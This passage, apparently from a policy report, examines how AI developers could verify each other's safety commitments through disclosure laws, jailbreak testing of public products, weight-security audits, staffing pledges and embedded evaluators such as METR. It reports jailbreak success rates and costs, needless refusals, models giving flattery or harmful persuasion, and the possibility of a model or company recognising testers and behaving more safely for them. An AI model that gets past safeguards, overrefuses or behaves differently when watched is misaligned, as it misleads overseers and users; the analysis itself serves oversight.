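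For models that do qualify, Kwon and Casper doubt that regulators could tell whether the summaries were accurate. Companies send summaries without the test data behind them, and neither state law provides an independent check. Both laws require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that its developer assesses in January and then changes every day through February. By March it might be much more capable, but if the company considers each change immaterial, it has nothing new to disclose until the next summary. They wrote before New York amended its law in March 2026, but the amended law is closer to California's, and their objections still apply to both.

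The EU rules cover internal use less directly. Kwon and Casper interpret the AI Act as covering a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but nobody has tested where that coverage ends. Developers must provide detailed reports on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators would mainly see the general safety process and any serious incidents.

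The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a similar law in Illinois, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of compliance. The penalties are still small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes.

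Companies may also write separate documents for regulators. Mowshowitz's commentary on Amodei's second essay notes that Anthropic produced a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". That seems a little unfair, because a company can reasonably separate its legal duties from voluntary promises that go further. But a regulator who reads only the legal document would miss some of what the company has promised its rivals.

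Rivals see almost none of this, because California keeps the summaries and incident reports confidential and exempts them from public records requests. They can read a company's published safety framework and the report that comes with each release. The company may remove trade secrets from these documents if it describes what it removed and why, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows that it must keep the full version for five years. From 2027 California will also publish a yearly report on incidents with the names removed. Because so few companies report, a developer could subtract its own incidents from the total and learn that another company had one, but not which company.

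California can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, a list that doesn't include other developers. If companies want each other to know when a model goes into heavy internal use, they will have to announce the date themselves. A rival could check that an announcement had appeared but would need inside access to find out whether the date was true.

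## Testing a rival's misuse safeguards through its public products

A competitor can check whether a model on sale will help with a dangerous request by opening an account and asking. The simplest test is to request things the model should refuse and count the refusals. The tester can then try *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules, and repeat both tests in other languages and in the company's other products.

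Testers with ordinary accounts mostly encounter two kinds of safeguards: refusals the developer trained into the model, and *classifiers*, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. They see much less of how the company checks its customers or monitors their activity over time.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. The tests covered misuse and other bad behavior, including flattery and sabotage. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have interfered with the other's tests.

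*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent built on Claude played the user in about 1,250 long conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the answers, almost always without being told which model had written them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when the set-up encouraged them to, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as OpenAI's o3.

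OpenAI (2025) put 60 forbidden questions to each model in roughly 20 variations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models resisted nearly all of them, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often. An automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3, but OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader tended to mark tactful redirections as failures, and Claude redirected more often. If the companies had agreed to treat such a score as proof of a breach, OpenAI might have falsely accused Anthropic.

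The Claude models also resisted some harmful requests in little-used languages, apparently because they didn't understand the requests. That protection would disappear once they learned the languages better.

A company's tests also fit its own models best. For one test, OpenAI reused prompts that its staff had developed by attacking particular models, so the test could miss weaknesses that only Claude has. Bowman and colleagues couldn't run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and they warn that many of their results won't apply to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. A rival would have to test each product separately. Outsiders can test a wide range of models. In 2026, *A Safety Report*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, covered chat models and image generators from American and Chinese companies.

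The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safeguards, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Bowman and colleagues therefore also counted needless refusals. In a set of extreme scenarios, o3 refused needlessly in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. Customers dislike needless refusals, so a company can gain business by loosening its safeguards, and an agreement would have to outweigh that incentive.

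Because the companies had relaxed their filters, the exercise mainly tested how well they had trained their models to refuse. But a rival with an ordinary account sees the safeguards working together and often can't tell whether the model or a classifier stopped a request. A promise about refusal training alone is therefore Checkable with access.

Each company published results favorable to the other. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, and OpenAI found that Claude was slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them. This is encouraging, but neither company was checking whether the other had kept a promise, and they might have been less fair if a bad result had allowed one of them to release a model early.

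### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses. Davies, who leads the team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that it had broken every system it tested. Over six months, the time it needed rose from 10 minutes for one model to 7 hours for another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

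Davies's team needed about 5 hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get it to help with other harmful requests. Davies also found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attack, and he attributes improved resistance to the companies' investment in safeguards. Rivals therefore can't assume that a company with a more capable model also protects it better.

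In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This suggests that good safeguards delay a skilled attacker by only hours. It doesn't show whether safeguards had improved since December, because hacking advice is a different kind of request from the biological ones.

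A competitor could run the same kind of trial, but a single trial is a crude measure. Suppose an expert tries once to break the safeguards of each of two models, and the safeguards are equally strong. If the expert is equally likely to succeed in each hour of work, the second model will take at least twice as long as the first about a third of the time, and at least 42 times as long (7 hours rather than 10 minutes) about 2% of the time. A rival would probably notice if a company's safeguards had collapsed, but not if they had become half as strong.

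Attack methods also improve. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. If a competitor's model suddenly became easier to break, the cause could be a better attack rather than weaker safeguards. The company testing it could partly check this by trying the same attack on its own model, whose safeguards it knows haven't changed.

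The nonprofit FAR.AI compared four companies' models in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its staff combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and experts guided the other 500. FAR.AI called an attack "universal" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

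| Model | Universal attacks from random search | Universal attacks from expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

This is strong evidence that companies differ, since FAR.AI tested all four models in the same way. FAR.AI also warns that someone refused by one model can try another, so a company's careful safeguards do less good while a competitor's are weak.

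### Why one success proves more than many failures

As with tests of a model's abilities, one success reveals a weakness, but a failure doesn't show that nobody else could succeed.

If a rival makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, which gives 0.2% for FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Fable 5.

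Even a very low success rate may not be reassuring. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a rival that makes 300 attempts has only a 26% chance of finding the weakness, but an attacker who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that testers made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced about 62,000 harmful results. Roughly 97% of the attempts failed, but every model was vulnerable.

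The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. OpenAI's 60 questions in 20 variations make 1,200 attempts. If a model resisted them all, the formula would put its failure rate below 0.25%. But if each variation works either on every question or on none, the test contains only 20 independent attempts, and the failure rate could be as high as 14%.

The limit applies only to the kind of attack the rival tried. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of its expert-guided ones. A rival that had tried only random attacks would have underestimated the risk from a skilled attacker by a factor of about 26. Repeated tries also matter. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a single prompt got past Claude Opus 4.5 about 2% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 3% of the time. When the testers continued the conversation, the rates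 were 11% and 25%.

Even when testers get past a rival's safeguards, the result can be hard to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards and ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model everywhere until 1 July.

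The weakness was real, but it may not have mattered much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic and the government investigated it for two weeks. Many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model they tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic called the weakness an edge case involving routine defensive work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models could check it.

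Amazon had mixed interests because it invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, but also sells models of its own. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive personally took the finding to the US Treasury Secretary. Rivals that test each other's safeguards would face the same suspicion about their motives.

Companies could reduce such disputes by agreeing beforehand which weaknesses are serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has published the first version of a common method for rating attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

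### A promise that rivals could test

Companies could promise that no more than 1% of an agreed set of published attacks will succeed on their models. A promise to keep safeguards "strong" would leave them arguing over whether it had been kept. Suppose a rival makes 1,500 independent attempts and complains if 23 or more succeed. A company whose safeguards fail 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of being falsely accused, and one whose safeguards fail 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of being caught. By contrast, a rival that estimates training compute from a released model would catch a company that used twice the allowed compute only 15% to 20% of the time.

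This promise is Estimable, and a frontier developer can easily afford to test it. FAR.AI's search cost about $14,200 on the models whose safeguards withstood it.

The promise covers only the attacks on the list, so a company can build a filter that stops those attacks and little else. Anthropic responded to Amazon's finding with a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks unreported techniques. FAR.AI says that meeting its own minimum standard, which is based on publicly known attacks, doesn't make a model secure. The companies could regularly add new attacks to the list, but they would have to agree on how difficult those attacks should be.

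### What a customer doesn't see

A competitor with a legitimate account learns little about how a company would treat a suspicious one. A government order to check nationality was the only reason outsiders found out that Anthropic couldn't do so in real time. A rival could test account checks by trying to open an account under a false name, but that would break the rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists both blocking and monitoring as protections. NTI's *Risky Business* describes OpenAI's finding that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably have to question a model for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. A tester who gets one harmful answer in an afternoon doesn't know whether the company has flagged the account. A short test may therefore make a model look better or worse protected than it is, because the tester can't see whether the company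 is monitoring users.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a group of approved American organisations. An ordinary customer can't check how Anthropic chooses those organisations or what they do with the model. Government testers may get a different version from the public. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the models AISI tested lacked the public versions' protections against cyberattacks. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not how well OpenAI prevents customers from using them for cyberattacks.

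**Silent changes between tests.** Anthropic fixed Fable 5 by adding a classifier, without changing the model itself. It announced the classifier, but a company could add or remove one without telling anyone. Test results also depend on settings. In Cisco's study, turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of longer attacks by about 45 percentage points. Safeguards can also improve between tests. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how its staff reported that several companies' models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the same name, made far fewer such attempts.

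Surprise tests would help with silent changes. In the earlier example with d = 0.9, a company gains 2 from a month's breach and loses 9 if a rival notices. Suppose the rival tests on one randomly chosen day each month. A company that loosens its filters for three days gains a tenth as much and has a one-in-ten chance of being tested during them. Short breaches are therefore no more attractive than long ones, and the tests deter both if each test has at least a 22% chance of detecting the loosened filters. Tests on fixed dates wouldn't work, because the company could restore its filters the day before.

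In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues add three objections to checking public products:

- The checks miss uses that aren't public, such as a large disinformation operation or unsafe research.
- A dishonest company might recognise the tester from the prompts or the internet address and give safer answers than usual, though they think this may be difficult.
- A tester who finds that a model is easy to misuse can't tell whether the developer's safeguards were inadequate or someone removed them with further training.

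The last question matters for deciding who broke a promise, but a rival that only wants to know whether a product is safe doesn't need the answer. It is more worrying if a dishonest company can recognize a rival's testing, because that would make every other result unreliable.

### Permission to test

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use a model to build a competing product or to bypass its safeguards. A rival that tests those safeguards breaks the second rule and may appear to break the first. Soon after the 2025 joint tests ended, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The episode shows that a company can cut off a competitor for commercial reasons.

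Independent researchers face the same rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for disclosing weaknesses, and a technical safe harbour, promising not to suspend researchers' accounts for doing it. Anthropic has gone part of the way by inviting researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, but the reports go to Anthropic, not to its rivals.

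Competitors could write a similar promise into a pact, with a ban on using the test answers to train their own models. But a competitor would probably have to declare which accounts it uses for testing, and the other company would then know which customers to treat with special care. Testing from undeclared accounts would give more realistic results, but the competitor could lose its legal protection.

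An independent tester could solve much of this problem. It could buy access through ordinary-looking accounts, and the companies could agree in advance not to punish it. It would also have to tell the rivals which company failed, and public testers don't always name the company. AISI anonymised the 22 models in Raconteur's figures, and the New York Times report carried by The Star withheld the name of a system that had explained how to make a lethal mixture. Withholding names from the public makes it harder for people who want to misuse a model to find the weakest one, so the tester should report to the companies in private.

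### Models that anyone can download

If a company publishes a model's weights, rivals can test the model on their own machines as often as they like. The developer can't see the tests, close a tester's account or give safer answers to a tester it recognises. It can't change the downloaded copy either, so two rivals can run the same test on identical files and settle a disagreement.

Models with downloadable weights have much weaker protections, however. Davies found them about 15 times easier to break than closed models. In December 2026, a tracker from the security company Gray Swan also showed that downloadable models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI found that further training can remove safeguards from both kinds of model, but the developer of a closed model can refuse to offer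 such training or monitor how customers use it. Anyone who has a model's weights can do this training without permission and leave out any classifiers the developer recommended.

The AI Security Institute found that recent versions of these models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Someone who removes the safeguards from a free model therefore gets roughly the cybersecurity skills that the best closed models had half a year ago.

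A developer that publishes weights can't promise that its safeguards will stay in place. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but nobody can repair copies that have already been downloaded. For these models, rivals would do better to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to publish. Everyone can see when a company publishes weights, and anyone can then test what the model does with its safeguards removed, but by then a breach can't be undone.

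## Weight security, safety staffing and research plans: what the public record shows

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can remove its safeguards, just like someone who downloads an open one. Rivals therefore have a stake in each other's security. If one member of a pact loses its best model to a government or a criminal group, the others' restraint has gained less time than they thought. But a rival can't learn from a customer account how a developer guards its weights, how many people work on safety, or what the researchers plan to try next.

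### Thefts that nobody notices

A thief can steal a model's weights by copying the file, which leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over the network at 10 megabits a second, about as much as two video streams, would take a little over nine days. A company that sends answers to millions of customers might not notice the extra traffic, and a government that wanted to use the model in secret would keep quiet about having it.

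A company with no known thefts may still have poor security. Suppose a well-protected company has a 1% chance each year of losing its weights and a badly protected one has a 5% chance. If a rival considers both equally likely and then sees a year pass without a theft, it should lower its estimate that the protection is bad only from 50% to 49%. The estimate should fall even less if some thefts never come to light.

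A 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, offers a better yardstick by defining five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises the method. The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and recommends preliminary benchmarks for the levels. To reach SL5, a company must plausibly be able to thwart "top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions", according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in May 2026 to turn that level into detailed requirements.

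An outsider can't confirm a security level like this, because it describes how a company would fare against an attack that may never happen. Governments also have trouble reaching such a standard. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo says that most US national security agencies have failed to prevent breaches.

Individual measures are easier to check. The voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 include several such measures, and Anthropic has described others.

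| Measure | What an outsider sees | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for people who report weaknesses in AI systems | The offer and its terms | The offer itself |
| Only staff who need the weights can reach them | At most a written policy | Access lists and logs |
| A programme to detect insider threats | At most a statement that it exists | Case files, which contain private details about staff |
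| Two-person controls (Anthropic) | A statement | An inspector who tries to act alone and fails |
| Training sensitive models on isolated computers (Anthropic) | A statement | Network plans and an inspection of the site |

A promise to offer rewards is Visible if the programme is open to everyone, but the programme would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. The other four measures are Checkable with access. A promise that nobody has stolen the weights is Not checkable, because a thief may leave no trace for an inspector to find.

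### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety resources on 5 July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

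Both leaders left in May 2024. Goldman (2024) covered Leike's public posts about his departure on 17 May, the day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Four days later, Kahn (2024) gave a fuller account in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

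OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, and nobody published the allocation figures. But several insiders gave accounts that matched each other and what Leike had said under his own name, which is good evidence that the team got far less than 20%.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because the wording left so much room:

- **Who could use the compute.** OpenAI pledged it to the problem, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. It could have counted their work too.
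- **When it was due.** One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the team got 1% in its first year, OpenAI delivered a twentieth of what it owed on the first reading, a fifth on the second and everything on the third. On the third reading, most of the compute isn't due until the year ending July 2027.
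- **What the 20% was a share of.** The pledge covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its capacity then doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6% of the total three years later.

Outsiders learned of the shortfall about ten months after the pledge, and only because insiders talked. They took a risk, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork. But a rival that relies on insiders has to expect that some companies will penalise them for talking.

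OpenAI could have made a similar promise that an auditor could check. It could have pledged a fifth of its chip-hours each quarter to a published list of projects and let the auditor read the records showing which jobs ran on which chips. That promise would be Checkable with access if the companies first agreed on which projects count.

### Who counts as safety staff

That agreement might be hard to reach. After the resignations, OpenAI said it had moved the superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the move might be justified but that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A rival counting the members of the dedicated team would have seen the number fall from about 25 to zero, although some of them may have continued much the same work. A company could also raise its count by renaming an existing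 product team as a safety team.

Departures are somewhat easier to follow than transfers, because well-known researchers often announce them. In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) had left. That figure depends on who counted as safety staff, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI hired replacements.

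A staffing promise is Checkable with access if it includes a number, a date and a definition of the work. Even then, staffing is only a proxy for the quality of safety work, since a company could fill the quota with its least experienced people.

### Anthropic's figures from November 2026

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from making models more capable to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic also said that it had addressed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, and that it was gradually replacing outside software components with its own.

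To check the transfers, an assessor would need dated staff lists from before and after, and would have to ask some of the people what they now do, because the categories are broad. Preparing documents for Californian regulators, for example, is compliance work, which is useful but doesn't make a model safer in the way that better monitoring would. The assessor would also have to look at hiring. If Anthropic moves 150 engineers to safety work and then recruits 150 others to replace them, its safety work has grown but its capability work hasn't shrunk, which matters more for a pact about pacing.

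The 18,000 vulnerabilities are even harder to interpret. The total could include thousands of trivial flaws that a scanning program found, or a few hundred that would have let an attacker reach the weights. The total also doesn't show how many remain.

An assessor could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search the same systems independently. Suppose one finds 600 flaws, the other finds 400, and 200 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a third of all the flaws, which makes the total about 1,200. Together the teams found 800, so about 400 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws.

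Spending is easier to count but is a weaker measure of results. If a company hires a consultancy such as Accenture for safety work, the consultancy will have its own records of the contract and invoices. An auditor could compare these with the company's records, but rivals couldn't, because a large consultancy's published accounts combine thousands of clients. Neither set of records would show whether the work was any good.

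### Research plans

A promise to stay out of a line of research leaves even less to inspect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the techniques and know-how behind better AI usually can't be isolated in a single file the way model weights can. They are spread over code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. RAND makes this point about theft, listing 44 ways outsiders could obtain such knowledge, but it applies equally to an inspector trying to confirm that a company is not pursuing an idea. The inspector would have to see everything the researchers do, including their informal conversations.

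Someone with that much access would also learn the company's most valuable secrets, so Coe and Vaynman's security requirement matters more here than for any other provision. A company might let an assessor count its chips but not see a list of the ideas it has tried and abandoned, because that list would save a competitor months of work.

Research plans also change for honest reasons. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it said it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" and would probably add entirely new areas. If a company tells its rivals in January that it won't work on a method and then starts in June, it may have planned to all along, or it may have learned something in between that changed its mind.

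The promise to stay out of a line of research cannot be checked from outside. Companies could still make narrower promises about events that leave records. Amodei's waiting period is one example, because it restricts the use of a particular model, which runs on machines that keep logs.

### What scorecards measure

Outsiders can't directly inspect weight security, safety staffing or research plans, so several groups have graded companies on what they publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only documents the companies had made public by the end of 2024, and gave a point when a document showed that a company had met an indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 363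 (76%). The whole group settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored worst on weight security, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two of the three points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and Meta earned none. The paper's figures for this area are inconsistent. Its abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but its table gives the data company Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten at zero.

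The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgement instead. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. It added press reports and the companies' answers to its own survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

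| Company | Wang and colleagues: all commitments | Wang and colleagues: weight security | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | 33% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | F (0.65) |

The two studies roughly agree on the order, which is mildly reassuring, but they mostly rely on the same kind of document. The institute says it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it.

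A low score can mean that a company didn't do something or only that it didn't show it. Wang and colleagues define a zero as a failure to find enough public evidence. Anthropic got a zero for limiting access to its weights because its policy described tools for managing access without saying specifically that they restrict who can reach the weights. It would be very surprising if Anthropic let all its staff copy them. A high score can also mislead, as when Anthropic earned all four points for labelling AI-made sound and images because it produced neither.

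A company's silence about a safety measure is stronger evidence that it lacks the measure if a company that had it would have little reason to stay silent. Suppose half of all companies run a programme against insider threats, and those without one never claim to have it. If 80% of the companies with a programme would say so, a company's silence lowers the chance that it has one from 50% to 17%. If 20% would say so, silence lowers the chance only to 44%.

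By this reasoning, a company that says nothing about rewards for finding weaknesses almost certainly offers none, since a reward nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure. Silence about security is much weaker evidence because publishing the details could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much harm. The number of safety staff is easy to publish and of little use to a thief, so I expect rivals to draw stronger conclusions when a company leaves it out.

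xAI shows how hard it can be to separate the two. It fell from fourth place to seventh in the Index in the same edition in which it failed, for the first time, to return the survey. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. That may well be right, but the grade can't show how much of the fall came from worse practice and how much from saying less.

Scorecards also reward things other than safety. The Index has one indicator for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could lose marks on the second for disagreeing with the statement. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks so that every company would control its own evidence. Their study therefore gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research, and Kahn's report from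 seven months before the cut-off could not count against it.

### Substitutes for inspection

**Published research** shows that somebody did the work, and a rival could count the different authors on a company's safety papers to get a minimum number of people involved. But it is weak evidence of the resources they had. The Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, at a time when, according to most of Kahn's sources, its shortage of chips was getting worse. A company may also hold back its best safety work because publishing it would reveal how its models are built.

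**Job advertisements** show what a company wants, or what it wants people to think it wants. OpenAI made its pledge in a recruitment notice inviting researchers and engineers to apply, and ten months later the team they would have joined no longer existed. Advertisements are better evidence when tracked over time. If a company advertises dozens of security jobs for a year and its employees' online profiles show that it filled them, it has probably built up a security team.

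**Security certificates** come from auditors who check that a company follows a list of controls. Anyone can ask to see a certificate, though companies often share the full audit report only under a confidentiality agreement. Common certificates such as ISO 27001 cover general information security management. They are evidence that a company isn't careless and little more, since a company can hold one without being able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* argues that frontier AI needs its own data-centre security standards. If auditors eventually certify companies against such a standard, the reports would suit rivals best, because they would show whether a company had passed without showing how its defences work.

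**Statements made under legal liability** are the strongest of these substitutes, but only when they are specific. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so American securities law now gives investors some protection against false statements by its chief executive, in essays as well as in the prospectus. But a claim that "dozens" of engineers have moved is hard to prove false in court. Publishing the number of safety staff in each annual report, under a fixed definition, would expose the company to much more legal risk if it lied.

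Court cases can also reveal facts, because witnesses testify under oath, but the judge decides which facts are relevant. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit, both sides claimed to care about developing AI safely. But according to ABC News, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". A rival therefore could not rely on the trial to reveal how much compute OpenAI's safety researchers received.

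## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

A company that won't publish how much computing power its safety researchers get may still show the figures to an outsider who promises to keep them private. Rivals can't fill that role, because no company will reveal its secrets to a competitor, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their costs, output and release plans. In 2026 the companies turned to third parties, mostly small groups that already tested their models.

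METR has already collected confidential information from several rivals at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant, let the participant approve which of its non-public information could be made public, and then published a joint report. A pact between rivals could use the same procedure. Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company.

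### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October, as it announced on the 15th in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The evaluators cannot see customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic also withholds model architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it when the question is important enough.

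NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

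These terms are much better for outsiders than the ones METR had before. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Three pieces of METR's work from the same autumn show what that control looked like. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of a company report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covered the speed of Anthropic's research.

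| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Opus 5.5, 22 September | API access for ten business days | Could review and edit METR's summary |
| Review of one risk chapter, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact anything |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Internal data over 11 weeks, and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had |
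| Employee-like access, from 15 October | Systems like those of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto, and redactions only in agreed categories |

Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and its feedback led only to small changes. But it could have blocked the review, so readers don't know how many others, if any, it blocked.

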